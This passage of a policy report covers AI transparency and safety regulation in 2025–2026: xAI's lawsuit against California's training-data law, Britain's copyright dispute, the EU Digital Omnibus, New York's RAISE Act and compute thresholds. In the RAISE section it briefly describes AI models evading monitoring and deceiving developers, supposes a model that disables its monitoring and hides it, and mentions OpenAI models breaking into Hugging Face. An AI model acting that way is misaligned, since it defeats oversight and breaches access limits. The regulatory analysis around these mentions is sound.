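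The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. The California law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because nobody who trained a model that year could have known that the state would later require a summary. But the claim fails if a company can comply without revealing a secret.

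California says a company can comply with its training-data disclosure rules without revealing trade secrets, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The summary xAI has posted names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Unless the state rejects that summary as too thin, xAI does not seem to have lost any secret.

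The free-speech argument concerns how closely judges should examine the law. xAI says California is forcing it to speak, so the state must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. In a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help customers choose between products. American courts give governments more freedom to regulate such speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), supported by 28 scholars and civil-society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label. It urged the court to use the lenient test for factual and uncontroversial product information, which upholds a disclosure rule if it reasonably relates to a substantial public interest and isn't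 unduly burdensome.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. He treated the required training-data summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom".

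The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. A win for xAI at this stage would only suspend enforcement against the company, because Bernal has yet to decide whether the law is constitutional.

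Other developers complied with California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no EU summary from either company in January 2026. One explanation is that the EU requires more detail. OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad categories, which would not satisfy the EU form because it requires a list of domains. The other is that California could enforce its law from the day it took effect, while the Commission had to wait another seven months. Both probably mattered, but two laws are too few to tell which mattered more.

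### The British fight over disclosure

In Britain the dispute broke out over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was unrelated to AI safety and covered subjects including digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. In December 2024, while the bill was before Parliament, the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. The government preferred a system like the EU's, in which developers could train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out, and it wanted developers to be more open about the material they used.

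Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the bill that would have made ministers draw up rules requiring developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used. The Lords passed a version of it on 12 May 2025 by 272 votes to 125. The House of Commons removed it two days later, on the formal ground that it would cost public money. Ministers said they did not want to settle one part of the question before dealing with the rest. The Lords voted for further versions before giving way in June.

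The resulting Act contains no duty to disclose training data. It required the government to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI that covered disclosure. An interim statement in December 2025 reported that 88% of those who answered the online survey wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while 3% favoured the government's own plan, the opt-out. In its report of March 2026, the government said that it no longer had a preferred option and would not change copyright law until it had more evidence. The report did not propose a statutory duty to disclose training data.

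This comes closer to a breakdown than xAI's refusal does. Ministers had supported openness in their own consultation, then rejected a text that would have made it compulsory. But the record doesn't show that the cost to developers was decisive. The government also wanted to attract AI investment, and it faced a real sequencing problem, because what developers should disclose depends partly on what the law allows them to copy.

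### Would separate rules have kept more signatures?

The Code of Practice already let a company sign one chapter without the others, but only xAI did so. xAI objected strongly to the copyright rules and might well have stayed out if the Code had been all or nothing, so the option probably gained the safety chapter one signature. Meta still didn't sign, and its statement, as reported by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, made no exception for the safety chapter. Putting copyright in a separate code would therefore have been unlikely to add many signatories.

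California went further by putting the two subjects in separate laws, and xAI again treated them differently. The day after it sued over AB 2013, xAI published a safety framework of the kind that SB 53 would require from 1 January. The lawsuit has not stopped SB 53 from working, but a ruling against AB 2013 could still threaten it, because a duty to publish a safety framework also compels a company to speak. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that the appeal could endanger other AI disclosure laws even if xAI loses, presumably because the judges could uphold AB 2013 under a test that other laws would fail.

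Delay is a stronger argument than lost signatures for keeping copyright rules separate from AI safety rules. According to British press reports in June 2025, ministers had planned a short bill that would make companies hand over their most capable models for government testing. They then decided to wait for a longer bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the testing rules by at least a year.

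Separating copyright from safety rules would have political drawbacks, however. Authors, musicians and publishers are well organised, and many of them care more about payment than about catastrophic risk. Including something for them in a law wins it more support in parliament, even if it loses some among developers. The votes in the Lords suggest how much support they can bring. Legislators might have found the AI Act harder to defend without its copyright duties, though companies might have signed up to it more readily.

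The other objection is that training data is itself a safety matter. AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit in a brief that a model can't be meaningfully assessed without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). For example, if the questions from a standard test were in the training data, a model may do well from memory, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that removing certain material before training is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses its data.

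The argument is sound, but the public summaries only partly address it. The EU template has a section on removing illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads is legal, so a developer doesn't have to say whether it filtered such papers out. California requires developers to explain why they cleaned their data, which could reveal more, but a sentence or two might be enough to comply, and nobody outside the company could check the answer. Researchers would need access to the documents themselves to find test questions in the data, and neither law gives them that access.

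For safety purposes, a confidential report to a regulator would be more useful than a public summary. The AI Act already lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, which must cover where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. Officials can read this documentation without disclosing it to rivals or plaintiffs, so a safety law could keep the duty to provide it and leave the public summary to copyright law.

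Unlike a confidential file, public disclosure lets people with no official role follow up on what a developer reports. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a 2023 study in which David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that prominent training datasets contained child sexual abuse material. Thiel could investigate because outsiders had access to the data. When a developer must name its large public datasets, as the EU template requires, anyone can see whether it used one with a known problem.

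## The Digital Omnibus and the postponed high-risk rules

European executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not delay the rules for developers of general-purpose models.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, used in one of the Act's eight sensitive areas, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, were due to follow a year later. Both sets of rules would require providers to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure.

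### The missing standards

The Act states these duties in general terms. The data used to develop a program that sorts job applications, for example, must be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The company selling the program has to work out how many older applicants make a dataset representative, and what records would satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards are meant to answer these questions. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following one has met the matching legal duty (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

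A company can comply without a standard, but it must then devise its own method and defend it if a regulator disagrees. It may also have to redo the work when the standard appears.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards by April 2025. That month Kroet reported that they would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, attributed the delay to the scale of the task and to disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their target was the last quarter of 2026, after the first high-risk rules were due to start.

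The companies' complaint proved justified. On 10 July 2026, about three weeks before the original deadline, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality, which the seller of the job-application program would need most, weren't expected to reach that stage until September, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The first finished standard, on quality management, was published in October. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that the rest were still in development.

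Public authorities were late too. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules. In the spring of 2026 a company could therefore be unsure whether its product was high-risk, how to comply if it was, and who would check.

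### The proposal and the failed talks

The Commission's original proposal, published on 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, such as guidelines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, stand-alone systems would have six months to comply, and AI in products 12 months, once the Commission formally decided that enough support was available. If no decision came, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

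This design could have produced a shorter delay than the one the EU adopted. If the Commission had declared the standards ready at the start of January 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied in July, five months before the latest date. But companies would have had to plan for a date they couldn't predict. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised them to keep preparing for August 2026 because the bill might not pass.

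The proposal also contained cuts that had little to do with the timetable. The Commission wanted to drop the requirements that companies make sure their staff understand AI and that certain systems be registered. It published no impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature", but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million.

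The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the Parliament quickly accepted the delay. The Council adopted a position close to the Commission's on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law (2026). Both wanted the two latest dates. By the time negotiators met on 28 April, they had agreed to make those dates fixed, IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* reported.

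The talks nevertheless failed after 12 hours in a dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to Foo's *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), some governments and some members of the Parliament insisted that these industries be exempt from the AI Act. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) described the Parliament as pushing for the exemption, with industry's backing, and the Council as unenthusiastic about a broad one. The Parliament was divided, however, and Michael McNamara, one of its lead negotiators, warned that moving AI rules into product laws could turn out to be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

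The dispute also put the agreed delay at risk, because the delay was in the same bill as the disputed provisions. If the bill did not become law by 2 August, the original rules would apply without the standards. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green and a critic of the package, complained that the uncertainty over the date left European companies that "did their homework" facing "regulatory chaos".

### The deal in May and the votes in June

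The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime but kept medical devices, toys and lifts in it. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit for these products because product law already gives equal or better protection.

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March. Most of the abstentions came from the right.

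| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
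| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The voting figures, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, don't fit a simple division between supporters and opponents of regulation. The Conservatives abstained because they thought the bill simplified too little, a complaint shared by the other right-wing groups and Renew, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Yet most Greens voted for the deal, which included a ban they had welcomed, while most of The Left voted against it. National politics also mattered. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, including much of the French Renew and Socialist delegations. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI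 Omnibus*, took these abstentions as a sign of growing divisions behind the comfortable majority.

The Council gave its approval on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

### What changed and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
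| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

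The main addition was a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic sexual image. Public anger over such images produced by xAI's chatbot Grok in late 2025 helped put the ban in the bill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from marketing systems meant to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A person or company using an AI system breaks the rule only if they use it to make such material.

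Parliament and Council agreed on the ban before the April talks failed, which shows that the EU was still willing to add some AI rules while postponing others. The ban cost most companies little, since few sell anything that could make such images, and those that do can comply by installing adequate safeguards. But support for it had limits. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Belgium backed the aim of a new ban that Spain had proposed but said it shouldn't hold up the rest of the bill.

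Negotiators softened or reversed several of the Commission's cuts. Companies must still "take measures" to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure any particular level. Providers must still register systems that work in a high-risk area but that they have judged harmless enough to be exempt from the rules, for instance because the systems only do a narrow preparatory task, though the registration requirements are lighter. Without a public register, outsiders would have little chance of spotting a provider that had underestimated the risk of its own product. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) reported that the deal also restored a "strict necessity" test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

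Industry got two lasting changes. First, the Commission must write requirements for AI into the machinery rules by August 2028. The law calls for protection "consistent with" the AI Act's, but how much protection is lost depends on what the Commission writes. Second, the law narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

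The delay also has a lasting effect because it gives companies more time to qualify for an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under the old timetable, a company would have needed to launch its hiring software before August 2026 to benefit. Now it has until December 2027, and can keep selling the same version afterwards. Many products may lose the exemption within a few years because software changes often, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns.

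The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which limits what this case can show about frontier safety. The high-risk rules mostly concern discrimination, unsafe products and errors in decisions about people. The requirement to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control comes from the general-purpose rules. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, giving it sole supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines.

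### A repair or a retreat

The Commission presented the delay as a fix for a timetable that had become unworkable. Banks, which use AI to score credit, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But more than 40 civil-society organisations argued in a mid-April letter to the Parliament that the package weakened protections against harm from biometric identification, AI in schools and medical AI.

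The order of events gives some support to each side. The best-known request for a delay, the executives' letter of July 2025, came about three months after the news that the standards would be late. But the executives also wanted to pause the general-purpose rules, which didn't depend on those standards. Political support for lighter rules also predated that news. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a report on competitiveness in September 2024. Between February 2025 and June 2026 the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from sustainability to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Act would probably have been trimmed somewhat even if every standard had arrived on time.

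The Commission's reasons for changing its mind are less clear. In July 2025 it refused any pause, although it already knew the standards were late, but in November it proposed one. Between those dates, the standards bodies confirmed that they were aiming for the end of 2026, and President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Either could have prompted the proposal, so the timing doesn't establish the reason for it.

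The choice of which rules to delay is better evidence, and it supports the view that the delay was a repair, because the rules postponed longest were the ones for which companies lacked instructions. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. But their providers had the Code of Practice as a guide, and their rules kept their date. The duty on chatbots to identify themselves, which is simple enough to follow without a technical standard, also kept its date.

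American pressure explains this pattern poorly. Vice-President JD Vance had warned European leaders in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, but a Commission trying mainly to please Washington would surely have relaxed the general-purpose rules first, since they fall most heavily on American developers. Instead, the Commission kept those rules and asked for more power to supervise the same companies. American companies that sell hiring or credit tools do gain from the delay, but European manufacturers, banks and software firms had at least as much to gain from the proposed changes.

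The argument that the Omnibus was purely a repair has two weaknesses. First, the AI Act allowed the Commission to write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies didn't deliver. These might have kept the original deadline or shortened the delay, though writing them would have taken time too. In April 2025, as Kroet reported, the Commission said it might consider temporary alternatives, but companies still had no full substitute for the standards as the deadline approached. Second, late standards can't explain the Commission's attempt to end registration or the special treatment of machinery. Those changes were meant to reduce the burden of the rules even after the standards arrive.

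The postponement therefore looks mainly like a repair, and the cuts that came with it like a modest retreat. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* judged that the original simplifications were modest and that negotiators weakened them further. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time. Both those who wanted a lighter law and those who wanted to keep the old one could regard the result as a failure.

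The case also meets the test for a breakdown, with a qualification. The Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the governments approved it that May. The same institutions then postponed its central duties before anyone had to obey them, and the new law's preamble gives a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected" as a reason. But the June 2024 election had brought many new members into the Parliament. Much of the extra cost also came from the authorities' own delays, so a supporter of the Act could vote for the postponement without changing their mind about AI's risks or what the rules should require.

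The new fixed deadlines could again arrive before the standards are ready. The law calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but doesn't move the deadlines if it fails. Only one standard was finished by October 2026, with about a year left before the first new deadline, so another request for a delay is plausible.

### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado went further by replacing its AI law before it ever applied, and missing standards were not the reason. The 2024 law required developers and users of AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on amendments in a special session in August 2025, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026. Companies already had guides to follow,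 because the law referred them to risk-management frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. They objected mainly to the duties themselves and the legal exposure. In May 2026, the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, but companies must still tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and offer a way to ask for human review.

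## New York's RAISE Act between passage and final text

New York, like Colorado, rewrote an AI law that its legislature had already passed. Both chambers approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to replace almost all of its text with wording from California's SB 53. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. It keeps the original 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, while California allows 15 days.

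### The bill that passed in June

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention.

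Before release, the developer also had to put safeguards in place, publish a safety plan, and send copies of the plan to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It could redact trade secrets from the published plan, but officials could ask to see nearly everything it had removed. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill", which fairly describes how it would have worked day to day. Developers wouldn't have needed official approval to release a model, and the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk, so each developer would first have judged for itself whether its model posed one. But the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court and sought an injunction as well as a fine, and a judge could then have ordered the company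 to withdraw the model.

The Seoul pledge of 2024 was similar, except that each company chose its own threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas in New York a court would have made the final decision.

### Six months of lobbying

The legislature didn't deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, which gave opponents almost six months to lobby her. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In December a political fund called Leading the Future ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had introduced the bill and was running for Congress. The advertisement said the bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The fund's donors included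 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

That same week, Lapowsky reported that Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with California's, nearly word for word. One person who had seen her edits guessed that the fund had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Money was also coming from the other side, as Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

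Hochul gave her own reason in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a reasonable complaint about the release ban, since "unreasonable risk" could mean many things. It doesn't apply to the fines or the reporting deadline, which were specific.

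The evidence is mixed on whether Hochul's proposal simply reflected the industry's demands. Tech:NYC, the local industry's lobbying group, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources. Hochul proposed deeper changes than the group was seeking. The flat $1 million fine seems to have been her own preference, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports.

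### Three texts compared

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes later, a New York practice called a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, the day before their new session opened, and she signed them on 27 March.

| Duty | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
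|---|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Safety plan | Publish before release and send to two state agencies | Publish online and review yearly | Publish online, "in detail", and review yearly |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Within 15 days, once an incident has happened | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
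| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The final law replaced a test based on training costs with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the largest fine for a first violation fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. The penalties section also no longer mentions injunctions.

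Developers no longer have to publish their safety plan before releasing a model, as Andrews notes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. This matters less than it first appears, because the final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a large developer to publish a separate report by the day of release, summarizing the risk assessments it made under its plan. A company can hardly write that report without a plan. The final text does drop the automatic delivery of the plan to state officials, although the new regulator may consider requiring it.

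The final text also keeps a weaker form of the release ban. A large developer must comply with its own published plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. If the plan rules out releasing a model that passes a certain danger threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the company chooses the threshold and may raise it, provided it publishes the revised plan and a justification within 30 days. New York can therefore enforce promises like those made in Seoul, but only for as long as a company keeps them in its plan.

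The bill that both chambers passed in June contained neither a compulsory annual audit nor a section protecting whistleblowers, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists both among the things the amendment removed. Cooley was presumably comparing the final law with an earlier draft. New York is still weaker than California on whistleblower protection, because SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

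### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline was the sponsors' clearest success. Its value depends on which events a company must report, and the governor largely prevailed on that question.

The June bill required a report of any critical harm. It also covered four kinds of warning sign, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" that the risk of critical harm had increased:

- a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested
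- the theft, leak, malicious use or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- a critical failure of the controls on the model
- unauthorised use of the model.

The final law uses California's narrower list. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- tampering with a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
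- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

In the final law, only the deception category covers a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the June bill would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law would not require a report, while a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might well have counted under the June bill as behaviour that no user had requested. Because the break-in caused no known injury, it would count under the final law only if the models had deceived OpenAI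 in the way the law describes.

For the incidents that remain on the list, the two states count the reporting deadline from different moments. California gives companies 15 days from the discovery of an incident. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, this means a company must report only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York gives companies 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, a company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

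The reference to reasonable belief may matter more than the number of days. If the deadline ran only from a determination, a company could delay it by delaying the determination. Hochul's signing memorandum mentioned only a determination, but the law includes both.

On a Monday morning, engineers might find logs suggesting that a model in public use has switched off part of its monitoring and hidden the fact. The logs would be enough for a reasonable belief, but the engineers would need ten days to rule out an ordinary software fault. New York's report would be due within 72 hours, on Thursday morning, a week before they finished. If discovery in California means confirmation, California's 15 days would start only when they finished, and its report would be due 25 days after they found the logs. The deadlines would then be 22 days apart, compared with 12 if both periods started on Monday.

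A company subject to both laws must in practice plan around New York's. It can't safely rely on California's extra time, because New York's regulator may share a report with other government bodies, and California officials could then learn of an incident before the company has told them. The company must also make sure that an account written in three days agrees with one written in three weeks.

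A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and a note of whether the company was using the model internally. The company may correct the report later, and the report is exempt from the state's public-records law. Most of the burden is having staff available, including on weekends, who can tell a bug from a reportable incident. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to set up this kind of triage.

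### Real terms or a lost core

The sponsors described the result as a victory. Andrew Gounardes, who carried the bill in the state Senate, told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the negotiations had proved that AI safety rules could go further than SB 53. Besides the deadline, they could point to the higher fine for repeat violations and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, a power California's regulator lacks. They had also changed some of the wording, so that a safety plan must explain how a company "handles" its risks, not merely how it approaches them.

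Critics of Hochul's proposal thought it removed the reason for having a New York law. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, so repeating it would add little except a second attorney general who could punish them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. That was before legislators won their changes, and it is too harsh a judgment of the final law. But the critics were right about the purpose of the June bill, which gave the state a way to stop a release on safety grounds and early notice of warning signs. Under the final law, the state can stop a release on those grounds only through the company's own plan, and it gets early notice only of deception.

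The RAISE Act is only partly a case of agreement breaking down over the cost of complying. After passing the strong text, the legislature voted for the weak one because Governor Hochul could veto the bill, and nothing suggests that members had changed their minds about the cost. Hochul did object to the burden of compliance, but she was not withdrawing earlier support.

### What the companies accepted

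OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said he still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", as Andrews reports. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, also applauded both laws, but as a starting point.

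The companies' later endorsement of the law does not necessarily mean they had changed their position. The best-documented opposition to the June bill came from investors, lobbying groups and a political fund, not from the developers in their own names. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, but it gives no source. Even if that is true, the law the companies later endorsed did not include the release ban.

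The four companies do not seem to have accepted the ban since. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, their representatives would not commit to automatically holding back a model that failed an independent safety test, according to 張. That is consistent with OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which gave federal evaluators no power to block a release.

Large frontier developers must now register with the state, which the June bill did not require. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the new office, known as DIGIT, opened its portal on 10 November 2026 and that developers have until 1 January to file. They must name their main owners and three contacts, renew the filing at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. A company that operates a model in the state without registering faces a penalty of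 $1,000 a day. Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

The regulator is new and small, and made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Hochul, who had taken the release ban out of the law, said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

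## Who is covered: compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Every AI safety law needs a threshold that determines which developers must comply. Because companies above the threshold bear the compliance costs, a company below it can support a strict law at almost no expense. People who agree that "the most powerful models" need oversight may therefore disagree once a draft defines those models. Legislators can also win over opponents by raising the threshold, which exempts more companies without removing any duties from the text.

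Lawmakers have decided which developers to cover based on the number of operations used to train a model, the cost of training, and the company's revenue. An early American bill was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

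| Text | Training operations | Training cost | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 for systemic-risk duties | No test | No test |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million | No test |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million | No test |
| SB 53 (2025), final RAISE Act (2026), Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Over 10^26 | No test | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |

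The White House's order of June 2026 has no public threshold, because the test for which models it covers is classified.

### Training operations

A developer can estimate the number of operations used in training from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from its hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days.

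The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call this number an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present. The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model that reaches it usually counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech doesn't count, because it can do only one kind of task.

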